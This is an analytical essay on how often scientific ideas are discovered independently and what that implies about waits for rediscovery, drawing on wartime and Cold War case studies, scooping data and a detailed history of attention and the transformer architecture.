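If discovery doesn't depend on who is looking, two groups of scientists who can't talk to each other should still find the same things. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies what happened when the First World War split science into an Allied camp and a Central one led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept Germans out of about half or more of international conferences until it ended in 1926. Stamps in the Harvard library show that a German chemistry journal that used to arrive 26 days after publication took about 500 days in 1917, and still took about 100 in the early 1920s.

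Iaria and colleagues collected papers published in 160 leading journals between 1905 and 1930. After 1914, the share of references to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to references to work from the author's own country. Scientists kept citing enemy research from before the war, so they probably left out the newer papers because they hadn't seen them, not out of hostility.

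Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of papers, all translated into English, to find out whether the two camps also began to work on different subjects. They used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that treats titles as similar if their words tend to appear in the same contexts, so that "manifold" can match "topology". For each paper they found the closest title from the author's own country, the closest from friendly countries and the closest from the enemy camp, all from that year or the previous four. After 1914, similarity to the closest enemy title fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to the closest title from home. Similarity to titles from friendly countries did not change significantly. The result hardly changed when they left out chemistry, the field most involved in making weapons.

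Clancy takes this as a sign that the two sides began to work on different things rather than making the same discoveries in parallel. Their work clearly diverged, but the study can't show that either side failed to make the other's discoveries. Before the war, many papers resembled foreign ones because they followed up foreign results. Cutting off the journals would stop those follow-ups, so the titles would become less alike even if both sides independently made every major discovery. The comparison also covers only about five years, so it wouldn't match a German discovery from 1915 with the same American discovery from 1922.

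The figures on output are harder for determinists to explain. American biochemists had depended heavily on German research and American biologists much less, and after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Across all fields, scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of foreign papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. If the best ideas were easy to replace, these scientists should have found substitutes for what they could no longer read. A determinist can answer that finding something yourself always takes longer than reading about it. The losses are compatible with a wait of only a few years for each idea, but they suggest that the wait was long enough to reduce scientists' output.

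### American and Soviet mathematics

Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, report that Soviet officials opened letters from abroad and required mathematicians to get special permission to publish there. In 1936 the authorities attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his best results for foreign journals. After that, his colleagues published almost entirely in Russian.

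By the late 1980s, the Soviet Union and the United States specialised in very different areas of mathematics. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but for every American paper on integral equations, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4, compared with only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran put much of the difference down to a few individuals. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow and attracted the teenage Vladimir Arnold, who later founded symplectic topology, a kind of geometry that grew out of mechanics. In the United States, John Milnor and Raoul Bott did important early work on the topology of manifolds, the study of curved spaces with any number of dimensions. Borjas and Doran write that Soviet mathematicians never replicated the research that followed, because they lacked "a similar chance originator".

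This is what opponents of determinism would predict, but some gaps had other causes. The Soviet state spent less on equipment, which held back computer science. A mathematician who had been in touch with Soviet colleagues since the 1960s told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous because it meant handling sensitive data. The government may therefore explain the tiny number of Soviet statistics papers better than who happened to be born where.

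Some of the Soviet research that Americans had missed was useful to them. Around 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Diaconis had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. After 1990, the share of Americans' citations that went to Soviet papers from before the collapse rose about 40% above its earlier trend.

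Determinists can reply that the two communities reached the same main results even though they wrote different amounts about each subject. Leonid Kantorovich worked out linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources, in Leningrad in 1939, and George Dantzig developed it independently in the United States in 1947. Stephen Cook in Toronto published the central theorem about hard computational problems in 1971, and Leonid Levin in Moscow published it in 1973. Borjas and Doran themselves mention another case, as an example of Americans failing to read translations. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite launched five months earlier had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth, which Soviet rockets had already found in 1959. These gaps range from about two to eight years, which is long enough to matter but much shorter than the decades that Diaconis's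 story suggests.

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in America doesn't settle the argument. Borjas and Doran used earlier careers to predict that American mathematicians would publish 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. Together with the 336 Soviet émigrés, they published 9,245, so decades of unfamiliar ideas produced no visible boom. But the number of research jobs barely grew and journals had limited space, so good new ideas would mostly have displaced other papers. The lack of a boom is therefore weak evidence that the Soviets knew little of importance that Americans didn't. Borjas and Doran think Americans did gain ideas from the newcomers.

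### What a list of famous cases can show

Examples like Kantorovich and Dantzig raise the problem of selection again. Clancy objects that lists of multiples show only that several people can have the same idea, because their compilers didn't try to survey discoveries in general. The 150 or so multiples that Ogburn and Thomas listed would be half of all discoveries if they had chosen from 300, but only 1% if they had chosen from 15,000, and we can't tell which from the list. The list also can't include ideas that everyone has missed.

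The LessWrong thread has the same weakness. Its contributors were asked for singletons and remembered the impressive ones, and few of them could have known about unpublished drafts that other people had abandoned.

A determinist can accept that most discoveries have no second finder, because most papers are minor and few other people would have been trying to write them. The telephone and the electric light attracted many inventors because people could see that they would be valuable, so we should study major ideas separately. Clancy largely agrees, since research on scooping suggests that scientists compete more over promising problems. He concludes that the "main trunk" of knowledge is robust, but the positions of the branches and twigs are not. Two separated communities would then share their most important results and differ in most of the rest, which is compatible with all the findings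 of Iaria and colleagues and of Borjas and Doran.

Clancy makes an exception for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Green fluorescent protein is an example from the thread. A researcher found it while studying how jellyfish glow, a subject with little competition. Much later, biologists realised that they could attach it to other proteins to watch those proteins inside living cells. Several laboratories tried this at about the same time, so the application probably didn't depend on any one of them. But the protein might have stayed unknown for much longer if nobody had been curious about jellyfish.

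The trunk argument also risks being circular. If determinists decide what belongs to the trunk after seeing what both sides discovered, they can't be wrong. As a better test, Clancy suggests taking the 100 most-cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the outside world during the Cold War and checking how many had a counterpart in the West. If most did, and the gaps between the two discoveries were short, this would be strong evidence that important ideas have backup discoverers. If dozens had none by 1990, determinists would have to explain why thousands of well-funded mathematicians had missed those results.

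It would be better to rank the papers by Soviet citations from before the collapse than by total citations. After 1990 Western mathematicians had little reason to cite a Soviet result that they already knew from a Western paper, so total citations would favour results without a Western counterpart. Someone should also write down what each paper discovered before anyone looks for matches, since almost any theorem would seem to match a Western one if described loosely enough.

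## How often ideas are found twice, and the wait this implies

Several researchers have tried to count multiple discoveries across a whole field instead of collecting famous examples. Their figures range from about one idea in 18 to one in 5,000, mostly because they counted different things.

### Surveys, secret deposits and patent disputes

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. He asked whether anyone had ever scooped them, meaning published the same result first. Clancy reports that 63% said yes and that 16% said it had happened more than once. *What Technology Wants* gives 1,718 respondents, of whom 46% reported one or two scoops and 16% three or more. The accounts differ in the details, but in both, more than 60% of respondents had been scooped.

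Career totals are of little use for judging a single idea, since a scientist who loses one race may also publish dozens of papers that nobody else was working on. Clancy therefore uses a question about current projects, and 1.2% of respondents said a rival had already beaten them. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5% of projects would be scooped before they were finished. The true share may be higher, because scientists can report only the rivals they have heard of, and anyone who had dropped a scooped project would have answered about the next one. It may also be lower, if some respondents counted papers that were only similar.

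The best data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication, usually two to six months after the deposit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases in which a second team had deposited a structure of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public. For example, a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited the structure of an enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and a team in Leiden deposited a structure of the same complex a week later. The Leiden team had collected its data seven months before the Irvine team, but didn't learn that it had lost the race until its paper was under review.

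Between 1999 and 2017 there were 1,611 of these races, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5%. Clancy's figure of 2.9% comes from a 2020 version of the study and is a share of proteins, not projects. The data include losers who gave up without publishing, because the bank releases every structure within a year, but they omit teams that were still at work when the winner published. There may have been many such teams, since it usually takes one to two years to get from collecting data to depositing a structure.

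Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to scoop them between submission and publication. The average answer was 27%, while the actual rate in the data bank was about 3%. The biologists overestimated the risk about ninefold, which weakens, at least in this field, Merton's argument that scientists' anxiety about priority is evidence that they have rivals.

In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) looked for new words instead. They listed the technical vocabulary of papers up to 2006, then searched for words that first appeared between 2007 and 2011. Clancy reports that 3,488 new keywords appeared again in a later year, and that 197 of these (5.6%) had entered the field in more than one paper in the same year.

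That percentage is probably too high, because one team can use a new word in several papers at once. Painter and colleagues checked for this in five keywords that appeared in every later year and counted 19 independent introductions in 22 papers. Such repeats can be much more common. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) examined 80 candidate papers and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had published their finding more than once.

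Even two unconnected teams that introduce the same word may not have had the same idea. The papers that brought "triglyceride" into evolutionary medicine in 2009 included one on rat lungs and one on metabolic disease in Samoa. Other scientists had used the word for decades, so the two teams had at most borrowed the same concept. The method also misses teams that describe the same idea in different words.

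Michaël Bikard's 10,927 pairs of papers are a better collection of twins but a poor basis for a rate. They come from PubMed's 29.3 million biomedical papers, which gives a rate of about 0.04%. But Bikard's method can pair two papers only if each has at least five citations and the full text is available for at least three papers that cite both. Nobody has counted how many papers qualify. If 1% do, the rate is about 3.7%, and if 10% do, it is about 0.4%. Hill and Stein add that the method misses rivals who never published and pairs in which one paper received nearly all the citations.

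Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. When two groups claimed the same invention, the patent office could open a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Clancy compares the 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period. Even if every interference was a true multiple, that is only about 0.02% of successful applications. Interferences leave out inventors who gave up when they heard of a rival, kept their work secret or never applied, so the count includes only a small part of all reinvention.

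Clancy also tried to estimate how often someone later reinvents a patented invention. In a large sample of patents, examiners cited about 14% as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. Many applicants overcome such a rejection by narrowing their claims. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of these rejections ended the application, which leaves about 8% of patents with a possible reinvention over ten years, or 0.8% a year. He puts little weight on this figure because some of the later applicants may have copied, and many people who could have reinvented something would have found the existing patent and stopped.

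### From a rate to a wait

If p is the rediscovery rate, the chance that nobody finds a given idea in one year is 1 − p. If p stays the same every year, the chance that nobody finds it in n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Clancy assumes that a project takes a year, with a 2 to 3% chance that someone else will finish first. At those rates, 54 to 67% of ideas would still be unfound after twenty years if their discoverers had dropped them, and the average wait would be 33 to 50 years. If a project takes two years and the same risk is spread over both, 74 to 82% would still be unfound. At a rate of 10% a year, only 12% would still be unfound, and the average wait would be ten years.

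The assumption about timing doesn't fit the protein data well. Hill and Stein could detect a rival only while the first structure was secret, usually for two to six months. A 2.9% chance over six months is about 6% a year, and over two months about 16% a year. After twenty years, between 3 and 31% of the structures would still be unfound, instead of more than half. So the protein data, Clancy's best evidence for long waits, imply much shorter waits, at least for proteins.

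Protein structures may be unusually easy to rediscover. Teams know which protein they are trying to solve, there is one right answer, and about nine in ten teams use the same technique. Several teams may also start at the same time because a new instrument has made a protein easier to study. In that case, a second team is most likely to finish in the months after the first, so the rate of rediscovery in those months would be too high an estimate for later decades.

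The formula also goes wrong if p changes. p may rise as researchers solve neighbouring problems, or fall as they lose interest in the subject. Even if the average rate is correct, the formula can be wrong because rates differ between ideas. Suppose nine ideas in ten have a rediscovery rate of 1% a year and the tenth has a rate of 16%. The average is 2.5%, so the formula predicts that 60% would remain unfound after twenty years. In fact 74% would, including most of the ideas with the 1% rate and almost none of those with the 16% rate. A single average therefore makes the typical idea look more likely to be rediscovered than it is.

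### Importance before and after the discovery

Clancy expects differences mainly because scientists can often see which ideas will matter. If five times as many groups work on a problem, and each has the same independent chance of success, a rediscovery rate of 2.5% becomes about 12%.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein tested whether promising problems attract more teams. They used what scientists could know before starting, such as whether a protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how many citations its structure would receive. More teams worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations. The most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Because this measure of a protein's importance used only earlier information, the teams' work can't have raised it.

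Other evidence fits this pattern but is harder to interpret. Papers on proteins that two teams solved at the same time received an average of 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. The most-cited scientists in Hagstrom's study were also more likely to have lost a race. Citations come after publication, though, so they reflect both importance that people foresaw and importance that surprised them. In *What Technology Wants*, the inventor Jay Walker says that someone has probably already thought of all the basic tools his company comes up with in a crowded area such as e-commerce, but he expects few rivals for complex systems in unusual areas.

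Few scientists work on ideas whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight, such as green fluorescent protein. If the one interested scientist gives up, the rediscovery rate may be close to zero, and even an idea that would later transform a field could wait for decades. Clancy's 10% for important papers is illustrative rather than measured, and it applies only to ideas whose importance people can see in advance.

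Multiples are far more common in counts that include only major inventions. According to Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams independently invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) examined about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia list. He found independent attempts or workable descriptions for 105 (55%), and for 72 (38%) at least two inventors succeeded or came close.

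These shares are high partly because the definition is broad. Potter counts Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a transistor, although Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built one with the materials of the time. He counts other people's failed attempts to make ammonia as well as Haber and Bosch's successful one, if their approach was broadly right. But he excludes Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, because Hancock worked from a sample of Charles Goodyear's. The definition also sets no limit on the time between discoveries. Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, and Samuel Morse started on his in 1832, apparently without knowing of such earlier work. The telegraph therefore counts as a multiple, although a gap of 28 years doesn't suggest a short wait.

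Potter doubts that ideas whose importance is clear only in hindsight are as fragile as Clancy thinks. His list includes some of them, such as electrical induction, and the share of multiples is still high. He calls this weak evidence because he didn't separate these inventions from the others. Another difficulty is that the list contains only inventions that somebody made. If half of the ideas whose value nobody could foresee are still undiscovered, none of that half are on the list. The ones that were found are also more likely to be those that several people had a chance of finding.

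### Multiples and misses by chance

Multiples can occur even if nothing pushes discoverers towards the same idea. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 ripe apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The number of hands on an apple roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for rare events that happen independently. If μ is the average number of hands per apple, the chance that exactly k hands land on a given apple is

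e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

Here μ is 1, so about 368 apples are reached by no hand, 368 by one, 184 by two and 80 by three or more. Of the 632 apples that are picked, 42% are multiples, yet more than a third of all the apples stay on the tree. Luck can therefore produce a high share of multiples alongside a large number of misses.

By the same formula, for only 1% of ideas to be missed, each would need an average of 4.6 discoverers, and 95% of the ideas found would be multiples. None of the field-wide counts comes close to that. Even Potter's counts, in which 55% and 38% of the ideas found were multiples, imply that 24% and 41% of all ideas were missed. Those ideas aren't necessarily lost for good, because the model covers a single round of discovery and an idea missed by one generation is still there for the next. The estimates also assume that every idea is equally easy to find.

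The psychologist Dean Simonton tested the model on lists of real discoveries. According to *What Technology Wants*, he combined several lists into 1,546 cases and found that the proportions with two, three, four and more discoverers matched a Poisson curve. The book concludes that who finds what is essentially random. The match is weaker evidence of how many ideas everyone missed, since a list of multiples has no entries with zero discoverers. Quite different assumptions about how discoverers work can produce the same proportions of pairs and triples but different numbers of missed ideas.

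Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, dispute that the counts fit a Poisson curve. They examined four collections, including Merton's 264 cases and a version of Simonton's with 1,434, and found more discoveries with many finders than the curve predicts. One explanation is that some ideas are easier to find than others. A few obvious ideas would then have many finders, and more of the obscure ones would have none than a Poisson curve with the same average predicts.

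Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. This doesn't follow, because the distribution of multiples can have a long tail no matter how many ideas are never found. Their method for identifying multiples in citation data is also loose. They treat papers as versions of one discovery if later authors cite them in place of the same earlier paper. So they call Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA independent of Watson and Crick's, although Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's work before he and Crick built their model.

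### What one rival can tell us

People who ask how long a particular idea would have waited usually have only one rival discovery as evidence. Theorems are convenient examples because it is fairly clear when someone has proved one. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, names several theorems that mathematicians discovered simultaneously, including Kuratowski's in graph theory and Reidemeister's in topology. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) treats independent proofs as arrivals in a Poisson process, where isolated researchers might prove a theorem at any time after someone first conceives of it.

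If proofs arrive at a constant rate, the waits between them are exponential. With a mean wait of m months, the chance that no rival has appeared after t months is e^(−t/m), which is the earlier formula in continuous time. Now suppose that one independent rival did appear after t months. We can find a 90% range for m by asking which values would make that gap surprising:

1. If m is very short, t months is a surprisingly long wait. A rival would take at least that long only 5% of the time if e^(−t/m) = 0.05, which gives m = 0.33t.
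2. If m is very long, t months is a surprisingly short wait. A rival would appear that soon only 5% of the time if 1 − e^(−t/m) = 0.05, which gives m = 19.5t.

The range for the mean wait therefore runs from a third of the observed gap to almost twenty times that gap. For example, two 2014 papers on attention, the weighted average that transformers use, appeared roughly a month and a half apart. That gap is compatible with a mean wait of between two weeks and almost two and a half years.

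The observed gap, here six weeks, is still an upper bound on the lag in that one case. The mean wait is how long the idea would have taken on average if chance events had gone differently, such as who fell ill or changed jobs, or the order in which people tried things. We need it to judge whether someone else would reliably have found the idea soon or the originator merely happened to have a fast rival. It also matters if we later learn that the rival had seen a draft, because the observed gap would then no longer be an upper bound.

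More cases would narrow the range. With five independent gaps from ideas with the same mean wait, the 90% range would run from about 0.55 to 2.5 times the average gap. But five AI ideas may well have different mean waits, and then pooling them gives a precise estimate for an average idea but not for any one of them.

### Why famous cases make waits look short

The range assumes that we chose the idea before knowing how close its rival was, but people usually choose an idea because its rival was close. Bell and Gray are a famous example because their papers reached the patent office on the same day. If Gray had been four years late, few writers would mention him.

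Suppose that twenty ideas each have a mean wait of five years, and that a writer picks the one with the shortest gap. That gap would average only three months. For a three-month gap, the upper end of the 90% range is 58 months, just under the true mean of 60. The entire range would fall below the true mean 64% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Publication makes this worse by removing long gaps from the record. The table shows what would happen if every idea became public a year after its discovery and all potential rivals then stopped working on it.

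| True mean wait | Ideas with a second discoverer on record | Average gap on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 39% | 5.5 months |
| 10 years | 10% | 5.9 months |
| 50 years | 2% | 6.0 months |

The average gap barely changes, although the true wait grows twenty-five-fold. Data from patent disputes have a similar problem. *What Technology Wants* cites a study by the economist Adam Jaffe in which both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other in 45% of disputes, and within a year in 70%. These inventors were close enough in time to fight over priority, so the figures don't measure how long an invention without such a rival would have waited.

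The estimate is also biased in the other direction, because some researchers drop their work when a rival publishes first and leave no record of it. Missing them lowers the measured rate of rediscovery, which makes waits look longer than they were. This bias is probably large in fields where everyone reads new papers within days, but its size is hard to estimate without a record of unpublished work like the Protein Data Bank's confidential deposits.

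A fairer estimate would use a list of ideas chosen without regard to whether they had rivals, and would include those that had none. If waits are exponentially distributed, the best estimate of the mean is the total time that all the ideas spent undisclosed and without a second discoverer, divided by the number of rivals who appeared. Suppose twenty ideas would each have stayed secret for six months, and only one gained a rival, after six weeks. The estimated mean wait from that idea alone is six weeks. When all twenty are counted, the total is 115.5 months for one rival, so the estimate is nearly ten years.

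## How long the transformer would have waited

The transformer is based on attention, which at least two groups found in the autumn of 2014. A team at Google built a network around attention in 2017, and no one else is known to have invented that network independently. The waits for attention and for the transformer therefore need separate estimates.

### From one vector to a weighted average

In 2014 a neural translation system usually had two parts, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Both were typically recurrent neural networks, which process text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it in a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The decoder received only one such summary, so a fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one. Cho and colleagues showed that year that translations got rapidly worse as sentences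 got longer.

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) kept a vector for every source word and let the decoder use all of them each time it produced a word.

1. A small neural network compares the decoder's current state with each source word's vector and gives that word a score.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.
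3. The decoder receives the weighted average of the source vectors and uses it to choose the next word.

Every step is smooth, so training can adjust the scoring network along with the rest of the system, and nobody has to label which English word matches which French one. When the trained system translated "European Economic Area" into French, it matched "zone" to "Area" and then worked backwards through the other two words.

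On an English–French test, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. Both systems had trained on sentences of up to 50 words. A version with attention that trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still higher than the 50-word system without attention. The best version with attention scored below a conventional translation program on the full test, but slightly above it on sentences without unfamiliar words.

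Most language models now use a later form of the operation, which comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The network computes three vectors for each word, called the query, key and value. To score one word against another, it takes the dot product of the first word's query and the second word's key, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Q, K and V are tables of these vectors with one row per word, so QKᵀ contains the scores for every pair of words. The number of entries in each query or key is d.

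Take the sentence "the cat slept", with d = 4, and suppose that the query for "slept" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| slept | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (10, 10) |

The weights come from e⁰ = 1, e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, each divided by their total of 11.11. The output for "slept" is

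0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (10, 10) = (3.3, 9.1)

Two thirds of the weight falls on "cat", so the verb's new vector contains information about its subject. In a real model the vectors are much longer, and training determines how the network computes them.

Without the division by √4, "cat" would have received 87% of the weight. Vectors with more entries tend to have larger dot products, and softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one word. This leaves training with almost no signal about how to improve the scores. If the entries of a query and a key, d in each, are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1.

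### What the 2017 design removed and added

In Bahdanau's system, attention connected two recurrent networks. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent networks and also used attention within each text, so that each word's vector becomes a weighted average over the words around it. This is called self-attention. A recurrent network can't start on the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth, but a transformer can process all the words at once during training, which suits GPUs. Information can also pass between any two words in a single step, however far apart they are. The disadvantage is that the number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length.

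A weighted average ignores the order of the words, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to each word's vector to mark its position. They also ran eight attention operations, called heads, side by side in each layer, because a single average blurs together different kinds of information. Much of the rest was already standard, including the encoder and decoder, small feed-forward networks between the attention steps, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

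The smaller of the two main models in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for twelve hours on eight GPUs and scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation. The best earlier single model in the paper's comparison scored 26.0 and took about six times as much computation. The larger transformer scored 28.4.

According to a note in the paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention and started the effort to test it, while Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the position scheme. Anyone else who had Uszkoreit's idea would also have needed something like Shazeer's contributions, or at least the patience to find out why a first attempt worked badly.

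### Two groups in the autumn of 2014

Dzmitry Bahdanau described how he came up with attention in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024. He was an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal and doubted that a sentence could be squeezed into one vector. He first imagined two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation, but this was too hard to build in the five weeks he had left. A simpler version, with both cursors moving in step, worked to some extent. He then thought of letting the decoder learn where to look, partly because he remembered glancing back and forth between two texts in English lessons at school. He thought of the method as a soft search, and Bengio added the word "attention" late in the writing. Kyunghyun Cho recalls in SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof.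 Kyunghyun Cho* that Bahdanau arrived one morning and explained the idea on paper. Cho says he sensed immediately that it would work.

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) appeared about a month and a half after the paper by Bahdanau and colleagues and described a neural network with a separate memory. To read from the memory, the network produces a key, compares it with every row, applies softmax to the similarities and uses the resulting weights to average the rows. Bahdanau calls this exactly the same idea, though he wanted to translate long sentences, while Graves and colleagues wanted a network to learn simple algorithms such as copying and sorting.

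Whether Graves had the idea independently is slightly less clear than Bahdanau suggests. A December 2014 version of the *Neural Turing Machines* paper cites Bahdanau's paper as a precursor. But it also cites Graves's own work from 2013, in which a network that produces handwriting takes a weighted average over the letters it has to write. The weights depend on position and slide forward along the text. Only matching by content was missing, so Graves probably didn't need Bahdanau's paper. Graves may even have influenced Bahdanau, who says he may have read the handwriting paper.

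The third candidate is Memory Networks, which Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook published in October 2014. Bahdanau describes its mechanism as similar. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues report in *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) that the original version selected the best-matching memory with a hard choice and needed training data that marked the relevant memories. They replaced the hard choice with a softmax in March 2015, when they already knew Bahdanau's work. The 2014 system therefore came close but does not count as a further discovery of the same mechanism, which leaves two discoverers.

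Bahdanau doubts that the idea would have taken any longer to appear, even if he and Graves had not been working on neural networks. He calls it "nearly obvious" and thinks it only needed GPUs fast enough to make people take the field seriously. Inventors often find their own ideas obvious afterwards, so his opinion alone is weak evidence. But it fits the circumstances, since researchers had already published on the trouble with long sentences, and older translation programs already matched source words to target words. The main reason to think the wait could have been longer is that a group at Google was getting good translations out of a single vector by using a better recurrent network, which might have persuaded others to keep enlarging the vector.

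If Graves worked independently of the Montreal paper, attention would have arrived at most a month and a half later without that paper. Someone would still have had to adapt the operation from sorting numbers to translating sentences, and there is a small chance that Graves did rely on the Montreal paper. A reasonable estimate of the delay is about a month for the operation itself, with a range from zero to a year. A single gap can't rule out an average wait of more than two years, but a wait that long seems unlikely because Graves's handwriting network and Weston's memory networks were so close to the same idea.

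In the same email, Bahdanau admits that he did not foresee attention as the core operation of a network. When he saw the transformer paper, he told his colleagues that recurrent networks were dead. He thinks attention was almost obvious in 2014, yet he and everyone else who read his paper missed its most important use for almost three years. This suggests that, without their originators, the transformer would have been delayed much longer than attention.

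### Near misses before June 2017

The earliest precursor is much older than 2014. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber designed networks with fast weights, temporary connections that one network writes for another while it processes an input. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show how close these were to attention. For each new input, with key k and value v, the network updates a table of weights W by adding a product of the two:

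W ← W + v ⊗ k

Here v ⊗ k is the grid of products of each entry of v with each entry of k. Multiplying the table by a query q gives the sum of the stored values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with q. This is attention without the softmax and scaling. With the numbers from "the cat slept", the result is 0 × (10, 0) + 4 × (0, 10) + 2 × (10, 10) = (20, 60).

Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in this comparison, but the algebra is correct. The older design's table has a fixed size, so with keys of four entries it can hold at most four associations without mixing them up, whereas a transformer stores every key and value it has seen. Schmidhuber's original version also had no separate query and used the input itself. The networks were tiny, since nobody had the computers to train large ones. If we define attention broadly enough to include fast weights, the idea took more than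 twenty years to come into wide use. This adoption lag supports Bahdanau's view that slow hardware had held the idea back.

The 2015 memory networks had more of the transformer's parts. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used separate vectors for keys and values, weighted them with a softmax of dot products, and marked the positions of words. They stacked several rounds of attention and added each round's output to its input. As a language model, the system predicted the next word about as well as recurrent networks did. But each round updated only the query. The vectors for the stored words never incorporated information from one another, so the network couldn't build up a richer description of the whole text as a transformer does.

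*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, June 2016) showed that a network could do without any recurrence on at least one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The system used attention to match words between the two sentences, then passed the results through small feed-forward networks. It got 86.3% right, the same as the best recurrent system in the paper's comparison, with about a ninth as many parameters. Also letting the words within each sentence attend to one another raised accuracy to 86.8%.

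"A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference" had tested attention without recurrence on an easy case. Matching similar words is often enough to compare two sentences, and the basic version of the model ignored word order completely. A sceptic could reasonably have doubted that the same approach would write fluent German. The model also applied self-attention only once and could only classify. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the paper's four authors, later started the transformer project, so this near miss was an early stage of the same work, not a rival effort.

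*A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, March 2017) used the name self-attention but was further from the transformer. Its model ran a recurrent network over a sentence and then took several weighted averages of the network's outputs, each focusing on a different aspect of the meaning. These averages somewhat resemble the transformer's heads, but the model used them only once, as a final summary, and relied mainly on the recurrent network. Lin and colleagues mention another group that had proposed the same mechanism at about the same time, so more than one team was finding self-attention in this weaker form.

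The strongest rival was a team at Facebook. One month before the transformer, the team's *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) presented a translation system without recurrence. It used convolutions, which combine each word with a few of its neighbours, and stacked them so that higher layers covered longer stretches of text. The system included learned position markers and residual connections, processed all words in parallel during training, and used dot-product attention in every decoder layer. It beat a leading recurrent system on English–German and English–French, and translated about ten times as fast.

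Gehring's system used attention to connect the translation to the source sentence, but it used convolutions to combine information from different words within each sentence. Replacing those convolutions with attention, which the system already used, would have given the team most of a transformer.

| System | Words attend to others in the same text | No recurrence or convolution | Each layer updates every word | Predicts or writes text |
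|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end memory networks, March 2015 | No | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Decomposable attention, June 2016 | Once, optionally | Yes | No | No |
| Self-attentive embedding, March 2017 | In a final summary | No | No | No |
| Convolutional translation, May 2017 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer, June 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Mostly" is there because repeated attention to a memory can count as a kind of recurrence. Gehring and colleagues came closest to the transformer in purpose and performance, while Parikh and colleagues came closest in principle.

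### The wait for an attention-only network

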